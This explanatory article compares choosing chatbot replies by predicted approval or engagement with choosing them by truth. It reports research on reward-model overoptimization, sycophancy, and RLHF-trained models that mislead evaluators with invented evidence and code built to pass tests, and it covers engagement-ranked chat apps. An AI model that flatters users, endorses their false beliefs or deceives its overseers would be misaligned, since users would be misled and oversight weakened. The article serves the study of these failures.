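# Selecting replies by their predicted effect on the listener or by their truth

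## How a reply is chosen from several candidates

A language model is a program that continues text. To reply to a message, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the reply ends. The same message can therefore produce a different reply each time. A chat system can send the first reply the model generates, or it can have the model draft several, compare them and show the user only one.

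The simplest way to choose among several replies is called best-of-n, or reranking. The model independently drafts n candidate replies to the same message. A second program, the scorer, gives each candidate a number, and the system sends only the candidate with the highest number. If x is the message, y₁ to yₙ are the candidates and r is the scorer, the system sends the yᵢ that makes r(x, yᵢ) largest. This process doesn't change the model. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing for each answer.

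Choosing among candidates can help even when n is small. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, an early system that used a web browser to answer questions. People liked its answers noticeably more when each was chosen from only four candidates. Choosing from 64 worked better than a version of the system that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts can draw on many more web pages than one.

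### Where the score comes from, and how it can train the model

A fixed rule can sometimes score the candidates. A computer program can be run against tests, and the answer to a sum can be checked against an answer key. Most conversation has no answer key, so developers train a reward model, which learns from rated examples to predict the rating a new reply would get. It is typically a language model altered to output a single number. A reward model trained on people's choices between two answers is called a preference model.

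Developers can also use the same score to train the model that writes the replies. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, they first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring replies more likely. Rejection sampling falls between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Developers generate a batch of candidates, as in best-of-n, and then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones.

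With best-of-n, the scorer's effect ends if the operator goes back to sending the first draft. Training instead changes the model's weights, so even a single draft tends toward whatever the scorer rewarded. A company can use both methods.

### Four things a score can estimate

Three kinds of score predict the listener's reaction. An approval score estimates whether the listener will rate the reply well or choose it over another. An engagement score estimates whether the listener will keep using the system, for example by talking longer, clicking or returning later. A belief-shift score estimates how far the listener's stated opinion will move from the start of the conversation to the end. Choosing a reply by any of these scores is effect-based selection.

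Truth-based selection chooses among candidate replies by estimating how well each matches the world. Changing the listener is one way to distinguish it from selection by predicted effect. If a nurse and a frightened patient ask the same medical question, the predicted approval for a candidate may differ greatly between them, even though its facts are equally true for both.

In practice the two kinds of score are hard to separate, because it is often unclear from the training data which kind it supports. OpenAI lists "How helpful is this response?" and "How factually accurate is this claim?" side by side as questions that people would have to answer carefully and that a reward model can answer in their place with less effort. Lambert points out that the winning answer in a preference dataset is often better than the alternative shown without being correct in any absolute sense. A preference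 model could therefore predict such choices perfectly and still not estimate truth.

### True sentences and accurate listeners

A reply can also be true and leave the listener worse informed. Suppose someone asks whether a certain supplement cures colds, and the reply is, "In a trial, nine out of ten people who took it were well again within ten days." The reply is true, but nine out of ten people in the comparison group, who took nothing, were also well again within ten days. The listener comes away believing that a useless supplement works.

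The truth of a reply and the accuracy of the listener's belief need separate measurements. Suppose the listener gives the claim "this supplement works" a probability p before reading the reply and q afterwards, and let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The belief shift is q − p. The gain in accuracy is |p − t| − |q − t|, which is how much closer the listener's belief has moved to the truth. If the reply raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.7 and the supplement does not work, the belief shift is +0.4 and the gain in accuracy is −0.4.

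A scorer built to maximize belief shift would rate that reply highly, and a scorer that checks only whether each sentence is true would accept it. Catching it requires both an estimate of the truth and a forecast of what the listener will conclude. Forecasting the listener's conclusions is therefore compatible with accuracy, as long as the score doesn't depend on the forecast alone.

### What selection does to a rare false reply

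The choice of score can greatly affect which reply is selected. For example, someone shows an assistant a business plan with a fatal flaw and asks if it is sound. The model points out the flaw in nine drafts out of ten. In the tenth, it falsely calls the plan excellent, and that flattering draft always gets the highest approval score, so selecting by approval would choose it.

If the system ranks by approval, it sends a false, flattering reply whenever the n candidates include one. The chance that they include none is 0.9^n, so the chance of sending a false reply is 1 − 0.9^n. If the system ranks by a perfect truth score, it sends a false reply only when every candidate is false, which has probability 0.1^n.

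| Candidates (n) | False reply sent, ranking by approval | False reply sent, ranking by perfect truth score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 72% | one in a trillion |
| 20 | 88% | one in 10²⁰ |

The model is the same in every row and both columns, and it flatters in one draft out of ten. But with seven or more candidates, a user of the approval-ranked system is more likely than not to get the flattery. Even a reply that appears in only 1% of drafts, if it always scores highest, reaches the user 63% of the time when there are a hundred candidates.

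The right-hand column is unrealistically good. Perfect truth scores exist only for arithmetic and similar tasks, and a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it in every draft, so there will be no better reply to select. A flawed truth score can also fail in the same way as the approval score. If it always overrates one kind of false reply, and that kind appears in a tenth of drafts, then 1 − 0.9^n applies to it as well.

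### How far best-of-n moves a model

Researchers describe selection pressure by how far it shifts the distribution of replies from what the model would have written without selection. They usually measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability with selection to its probability without it, averaged over the replies actually sent. The divergence is zero when selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

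For best-of-n the divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. The formula comes from treating each draft as a percentile u in the scorer's ranking. A single random draft is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. Much of the literature treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely replies, one of which scores higher. Drafting more candidates can at most raise the better reply's probability from one half to one, a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every individual reply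 is improbable and n is modest, so that the model hardly ever drafts the same reply twice.

For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and for n = 20 it is 2.05. A divergence of 2.05 is what results from accepting only replies from a set, fixed in advance, that the model produces about one time in eight. The bound grows slowly with n. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached a divergence of around 10 before performance on the real goal began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that divergence.

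This yardstick measures distance and nothing else. Twenty candidates ranked by approval and twenty ranked by truth come under the same bound.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse reply

Selecting more strongly for an imperfect score often helps at first and then does harm. This is called overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to chart it carefully for language models. Having people judge every reply would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they selected replies by the proxy's score, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning,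 and measured how the gold score changed.

Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. It was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked up to n = 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave better results.

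That experiment did not measure truth. The gold model stood for human preference, so Gao and colleagues showed that selecting too strongly for predicted approval eventually lowers actual approval. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured correctness directly in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They generated up to 512 answers per question with a small open model and used a public reward model to choose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

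*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares part of the explanation to the winner's curse in auctions. The top-scoring reply tends to be one the scorer overrated, just as the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. But an overrated reply can still be the best candidate. Gao and colleagues show that if the scorer's errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, the winner's true value keeps rising with its score, though more slowly than the score suggests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a scorer that is off by the same amount on every reply still ranks them perfectly. True quality declines only if the scorer's errors favor bad replies among the candidates that selection picks out.

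*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of a scorer that overrates a rare bad reply. A model produces a good reply (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The scorer gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. It would look fine in any ordinary test because it ranks the two common replies correctly. Under best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring candidate, the average quality of the selected reply rises from 0.74 with one candidate to 0.84 with four, because the good reply now usually beats the mediocre one. The average falls to 0.73 with twenty candidates and to 0.47 with a hundred, when the bad reply appears in nearly every batch and wins.

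Training can produce the same pattern. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on legal questions, the score used for training rose while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

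Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can degrade once n passes a critical threshold, but decline is not inevitable at every n. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible courses as n grows: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or decline from the start. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined how common the bad cases are in *Whether or Where?*. They start from the point that a large n tests only the top of the scorer's range; with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of drafts about half the time. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, making 65 combinations, with 32 candidates per question. In six combinations, drafts with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. The results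 are fairly reassuring about those tasks, but the study did not test more than 32 candidates.

In the other 59 combinations, high-scoring drafts were correct at least as often as average ones. Lambert likewise notes that training on preferences alone improves models at mathematics and coding. Listeners often prefer true answers, since code that doesn't run annoys them and they stop asking for directions from someone who gets them lost. Selecting by predicted approval or return visits then gives much the same reply as selecting by estimated truth. But this depends on the listener being able to notice the error and minding it. The owner of the flawed business plan may do neither until the money is gone. The question is what selection does in cases like that one, where the reply people like best isn't the true one.

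## Reward models that predict which answer people will prefer

Developers fit a preference model to people's choices by looking for scores that are higher for the chosen replies than for the rejected ones. The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to message x, the probability that a person picks y over another reply y′ is

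1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

The predicted probability that one reply will be chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two replies with equal scores should each be chosen half the time. A reply that leads by one point should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points should be chosen 88% of the time. Training adjusts the preference model's weights until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

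Suppose someone asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. One reply agrees, and the other correctly explains that muscle can't turn into fat. If 60 out of 100 people pick the agreeing reply, a perfectly fitted reward model scores it ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, above the correct one. If 60 pick the correct reply instead, that reply scores 0.41 points higher. The model is fitted only to people's choices, so its scores reflect truth only as far as those choices do.

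*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of where approval and truth differ. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), it found that a reply matching the user's beliefs was more likely to win a comparison, even after the analysis allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training recipe described earlier. Previous work had shown, mostly by observation, that some kinds of sycophancy grow after such training, but it had not separated the effect of the learned score from that of the training method. Shapira and colleagues aimed to trace the whole path from people's choices to the model's behavior.

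### Reward tilt

One analysis covers messages in which the user signals a false belief. It divides the model's possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. The reward tilt is the reward model's average score for the endorsing replies minus its average for the correcting ones. A positive tilt means the reward model favors agreeing with the mistake.

A tilt can only come from comparisons between an endorsing reply and a correcting one. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the tilt equals the average log-odds with which they pick the endorsing reply in these mixed pairs, so its sign can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose nine-tenths of the endorsing replies are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. People then pick the endorsing reply in 54% of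 mixed pairs, but the tilt is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09). Under the formula, a 1% win rate implies a very low score, which lowers the average.

A tilt's effect on the replies users see depends on how the system uses the score. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a draft at percentile u by n·u^(n−1), the density given earlier. Agreement with the false belief therefore rises exactly when the average of u^(n−1) is higher among endorsing drafts than among correcting ones. With two candidates, this means endorsing drafts must have the higher average percentile. With twenty, the multiplier is about 0.3 for a draft at the 80th percentile and about 16.5 for one at the 99th, so the result depends mainly on which kind of draft is more likely to score in the top few percent.

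Reinforcement learning has a similar condition. In an idealized version, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. This multiplies the odds of endorsing the mistake by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among endorsing replies and m₀ is its average among correcting ones, so the odds rise when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose a model endorses a mistake 20% of the time, and all its endorsing replies score one point more than all its correcting ones. With β = 2, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the trained model endorses the mistake 65% of the time.

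Light training increases agreement if the tilt is positive and decreases it if the tilt is negative. Heavy training can have the opposite effect, because e^(βr) gives the highest scores so much weight that a few unusual replies can outweigh the rest. If a model almost never endorses the mistake before training, light training can increase agreement only slightly.

### How common the tilt is

To measure tilt, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a test set from the 2023 sycophancy paper. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer. In others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. The researchers generated 128 replies to each prompt, half with an instruction to support the user's position and half with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They then scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: one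 based on DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), one based on OpenLLaMA (3 billion), and Beaver (7 billion).

The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. On most prompts, then, the reward models scored the correction higher, so selecting by predicted approval would usually have helped, but it would have done harm on a large minority.

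The 30–40% figure is rough. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, and the supportive ones may also have been warmer or more confident. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the preference could be for that style. Some of the prompts also don't clearly involve a false belief. In one, the user asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue.

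A second experiment tested whether a prompt's tilt predicts the effect of selecting replies by score. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of their tilt, drew candidate replies from a different language model and selected the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. As the number of candidates grew, the selected reply endorsed the user's mistake more often on positive-tilt prompts and less often on negative-tilt prompts. This experiment provides better evidence than the first because the language model wrote its replies without being told which side to take. That model also endorsed mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

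### Penalizing agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. For a given message, λ is (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. In the example where endorsing replies score one point too high, λ is 1, and the trained model again endorses the mistake 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction stays closer to the result of ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence, than any other way to stop training from increasing agreement. It changes the balance between endorsing and correcting replies but keeps the relative probabilities that ordinary training gives the replies within each group. Since computing a separate λ for every message would take too much computation, they also derive a version with one penalty for all messages.

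The penalty doesn't make a model less sycophantic than it was before training. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

Knowing when to apply the penalty is harder. A developer needs a detector for agreement, but agreement can be subtle, as when a reply mentions only the facts that support a belief without endorsing it. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Penalizing all agreement would also punish the model for agreeing with people who are right, so the developer needs an estimate of whether the user's belief is true, which the preference model doesn't supply.

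### Replies that could weaken a user's own judgment

The reward models in those tests were small and public. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger one as part of a study of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant. Sharma had also led the 2023 sycophancy paper, but this study covered more than false statements. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential."

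Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, 0.076% had a severe potential to distort beliefs, which was the most common kind of severe case. Where beliefs were at risk, it was usually because the assistant sycophantically validated them, such as by confirming a user's suspicion that colleagues and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Outright fabrication was uncommon.

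The researchers also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on a moral judgment that wasn't theirs. Those transcripts often contained expressions of regret, so users seem to have given lower ratings when they noticed the harm.

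These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody saw how the same user would have rated a different reply, so the ratings can't show that the risky content itself earned the approval. A best-of-n experiment gives better evidence because it compares different replies to the same message.

For that experiment, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a claim or decide what the user should do. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a smaller model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then drafted 32 replies to each conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. If a user asked for a moral verdict, giving one directly counted as disempowering, but turning the question back to the user's own values did not.

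The researchers ranked the drafts with three scorers. One was a preference model about the size of Sonnet 4.5, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The other two were artificial and set the upper and lower limits for comparison. One always chose a disempowering reply if the drafts included one, and the other always avoided such replies if possible. With the preference model, selecting from more drafts neither reduced the rate of disempowering replies nor raised it substantially.

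This effect is close to null, and weaker than the thumbs-up data would suggest. It doesn't support the idea that this preference model strongly rewards disempowerment, but it does show that the model offered little protection against it, even though it was trained to favor honest and harmless replies. A flat average could also hide opposite effects on different prompts, like the positive and negative tilts that Shapira and colleagues found, but we can't tell from the overall rate.

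The result has other limitations. The prompts were synthetic and chosen to provoke trouble. The grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, or to replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best." The experiment also doesn't measure accuracy, since a direct answer to a moral question may weaken someone's judgment without containing anything false.

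### Raters who became easier to mislead

If people reward convincing answers, training a model on their choices might teach it to be convincing even when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. It used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

In one task, reading comprehension, the model saw a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The researchers trained it in two ways, with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments and with one built from users' comparisons of two models' replies on Chatbot Arena, a public site. For the other task, programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each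 problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

New evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after training. The 35 people on the reading task had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten students on the programming task had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

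| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. Each reading question had only two options, so the 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing. Evaluators spent about as much time on the trained model's answers as on the original model's, or slightly more. In the reading task, both models made up evidence. The original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read and could still pass every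 test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, which may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism is about the training, and the evaluators' mistakes in the table were real. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that answers tuned to a bad score can fool careful people, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces such answers.

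### A model in which comparison rewards the truth

There is also a theoretical case that human comparisons can reward honesty. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, analyze a game in which a judge hears two speakers, an expert who knows the answer exactly and a quack who knows nothing about it, and must select one. Each speaker only wants to be selected, while the judge only wants to select the expert. In their application to AI, the expert is a chatbot with access to the right data or tools, the quack is a chatbot without that access, and the judge is a person comparing their answers.

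In the basic version, the true answer is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The speakers know which of them is the expert, and they answer at the same time. The judge has a private signal of the true answer that is off by at most some known amount. If that amount is 0.5 and her signal is 0.2, she can rule out any answer below −0.3 or above 0.7. The expert's true answer always falls within this range. If the quack's answer falls outside it, the judge knows who the expert is. If both answers fall within it, she has no reason to think one speaker more credible than the other.

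Whether the system works depends on how the judge breaks these ties. With a maximum error of 0.5, a quack who guesses 0 passes the test half the time, while one who guesses 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the judge tossed a coin in every tie, the quack would stick to moderate answers, which Hörner and Onuchic compare to sycophancy because the judge is most likely to find them plausible. In the judge's best equilibrium (an equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player gains by changing alone), she favors the more extreme answer, meaning the one farther from the middle of the range and less likely to seem plausible in advance. A quack who answers 1 then wins 83% of the ties they reach, and one who answers 0 wins 42%. Every guess now has the same overall chance of selection, about 21%, so the quack gains nothing by telling the judge what she expects to hear.

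The expert does best by telling the truth. Every answer works equally well for someone who doesn't know the number, so the expert, who does know it, gains nothing by moving away from the truth and risks failing the judge's test. The judge selects the expert about 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that she couldn't do better under any other procedure, including a longer debate. The expert also stays honest in versions where extreme answers are rarer, one speaker starts with a better reputation, or both speakers are imperfectly informed and the quack has a degraded version of the expert's information. The quack does pander in some of these versions. For example, if the judge starts out 60% confident in the quack, he avoids the outer third of the range on each side.

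The result shows that comparison favors truth under certain conditions, but real ratings often don't meet them. The most important condition is that the judge's private signal is centered on the true answer. A user who believes that muscle turns into fat has a signal centered on a false one, and may reject the correct reply first. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because raters then bring their own misconception to the comparison. They haven't tested this, but the conjecture would apply to any system that learns from its users' own ratings.

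The judge in the game also cares only about finding the informed speaker, whereas raters may choose the kinder or better-written reply, and a preference model learns from those choices too. When two answers seem equally credible, the judge has to favor the one she found less likely in advance. She loses nothing by doing so but gains nothing in that comparison, so there is little reason to expect untrained raters to adopt the habit. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence from 2023 that suggests the opposite tendency. Replies that match the user's beliefs do better in human preference data, and selecting replies with preference models sometimes makes them less truthful.

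The game fits a contest between two chatbots with different sources of information, which Chatbot Arena can resemble. It fits best-of-n poorly because all the candidates come from one model with the same knowledge, so there may be no informed speaker to find. Even where the game fits, the honest equilibrium is one of several. In another, both speakers say things unrelated to the truth and the judge picks at random. Proving that an honest equilibrium exists therefore doesn't show that training will reach it.

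The game suggests a possible remedy, in which developers ask raters to choose the better-informed answer, give them some independent evidence, and tell them to favor the less expected answer when they can't decide. In Bradley–Terry terms, if the expected answer is the one that endorses the user's mistake, each tie broken this way lowers both the odds of endorsement and the reward tilt. The instruction would help only when raters are undecided, so it wouldn't affect a rater who is confident in a false belief.

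## Ranking for engagement in a chat app and in social media feeds

An engagement scorer can learn from what users already do, such as sending another message, asking for a different reply or coming back the next day, whereas training a preference model requires people to compare or rate replies. A busy app collects millions of these engagement records at almost no cost, and nobody has to judge whether a reply was good or true.

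### Chai's engagement scorer

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company selected the chatbots' replies. The team used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

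The team labeled past replies in two main ways. In the first, they counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages. With K = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation are engaging and the last two are not. In the second, they counted a reply as engaging unless the user pressed the button for a new version. Both labels are noisy. Under the first, for example, a user who stops for dinner leaves the same record as one who stops out of boredom.

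The reward model was a small language model, usually GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Given the recent conversation and a candidate reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would get the "engaging" label. The app used best-of-n sampling, generating four candidates and sending the one with the highest estimate.

Irvine and colleagues tested this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. Most of the tests ran for about twelve hours and measured the average number of user messages per conversation. The best result was a gain of about 70% over sending a single draft. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a tenfold larger reward model added about 5. Choosing from sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but the team kept to four because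 of cost and delay. An extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

A longer test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. It compared three scorers with no scorer at all.

| The scorer predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
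| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise means about 13 were. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The scorer that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so the two measures of engagement aren't interchangeable. The headline gains of 70% in conversation length and 30% in retention come from different tests, and the scorer that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%.

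Irvine and colleagues showed that choosing each reply from only four drafts, without changing the chatbot's weights, can noticeably change how many people keep using a product. They did not measure the accuracy of the replies or the welfare of the users, so their results don't show whether the selected replies were false more often than the rejected ones.

### Side effects of different signals

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked at the content of the selected replies. They trained several scorers on 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, had sent to users. Each scorer predicted a different feature of the user's next message. The researchers generated 20 candidate replies per conversation, selected one with each scorer, and had crowdworkers compare the selected replies with BlenderBot's usual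 ones. A language model labeled whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Reply selected for the chance that the user will | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual reply | – | 17% | 9% |
| Answer at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer in 20 or more words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
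| Answer joyfully in 5 or more words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The "answer at all" signal is nearly the same as Chai's first label. Selecting for it increased controversial replies by almost half, and crowdworkers didn't prefer the results. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of these replies provoke the user into responding. Selecting for joy halved the controversial replies, though they warn that this could steer the chatbot away from serious subjects such as injustice or a bad day.

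None of these labels covers factual accuracy. The closest is insincerity, which includes deceit. Insincerity was 20% for the usual replies, 21% for those chosen by the "answer at all" scorer and 22.5% for those chosen by the joy scorer, so the friendliest replies were no more sincere than the usual ones.

### Meta's social chat models

Meta, a much larger company, has also published its own account. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built them from its own 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1.

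The main score came from a preference model. Trained annotators compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict user behavior, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumbs-up, or write a complaint. It ended up using only two of these predictions, the chance of continuing and the chance of a thumbs-up, to help rank candidate replies for rejection sampling.

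After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth was the average share of the test period on which users engaged, and engagement depth was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions improved on the model they were tested against, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than better text. Letting characters generate pictures on request added 1.7% to breadth, and a later version, which could also send them unasked and included other changes, gained another 2.1%.

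Version 12 was the exception. Meta had pushed it hard toward high scores in training, and the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Engagement breadth barely changed and depth was 2.9% lower. Gao and colleagues had measured this kind of overoptimization in the laboratory. Meta then aimed to keep the win rate below 65% and treated a gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning.

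Meta also did not use predicted user behavior as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained on that signal could learn to flatter. The signal also penalized clarifying questions, because users tended to wait for the final answer before reacting.

These safeguards mostly protect against errors in predicting engagement. If flattery or a comforting falsehood does bring people back, the win-rate limit won't catch it, because predicted and actual engagement will rise together. Meta also used other safeguards, including automatic safety filters, human review and adversarial testing before release, and tracked faults such as excessive emojis and characters that broke their instructions.

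The report measures accuracy only with standard benchmarks. Version 7, the last before launch, scored 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it came from. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 50.5% compared with 68.0%. The report gives no benchmark scores for later versions, so it doesn't show how training on public traffic affected accuracy. The benchmarks also don't test whether a character tells its user the truth about the user's own situation. Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' welfare.

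### How feeds rank posts

Social media feeds used the same method before chatbots did. The feed collects candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to react to each in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(repost) + w₃·P(reply) + …

X's 2026 description of its For You feed follows this outline, with a language model making the predictions. The operator sets the weights by judging what each reaction is worth. According to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, the code Twitter released in 2023 apparently gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet.

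Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. If only those two reactions count, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32. A false claim about a local school has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 1.09 and ranks above the photo. The likely reply may well be "this is wrong," but it raises the score as much as a thank-you would.

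### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

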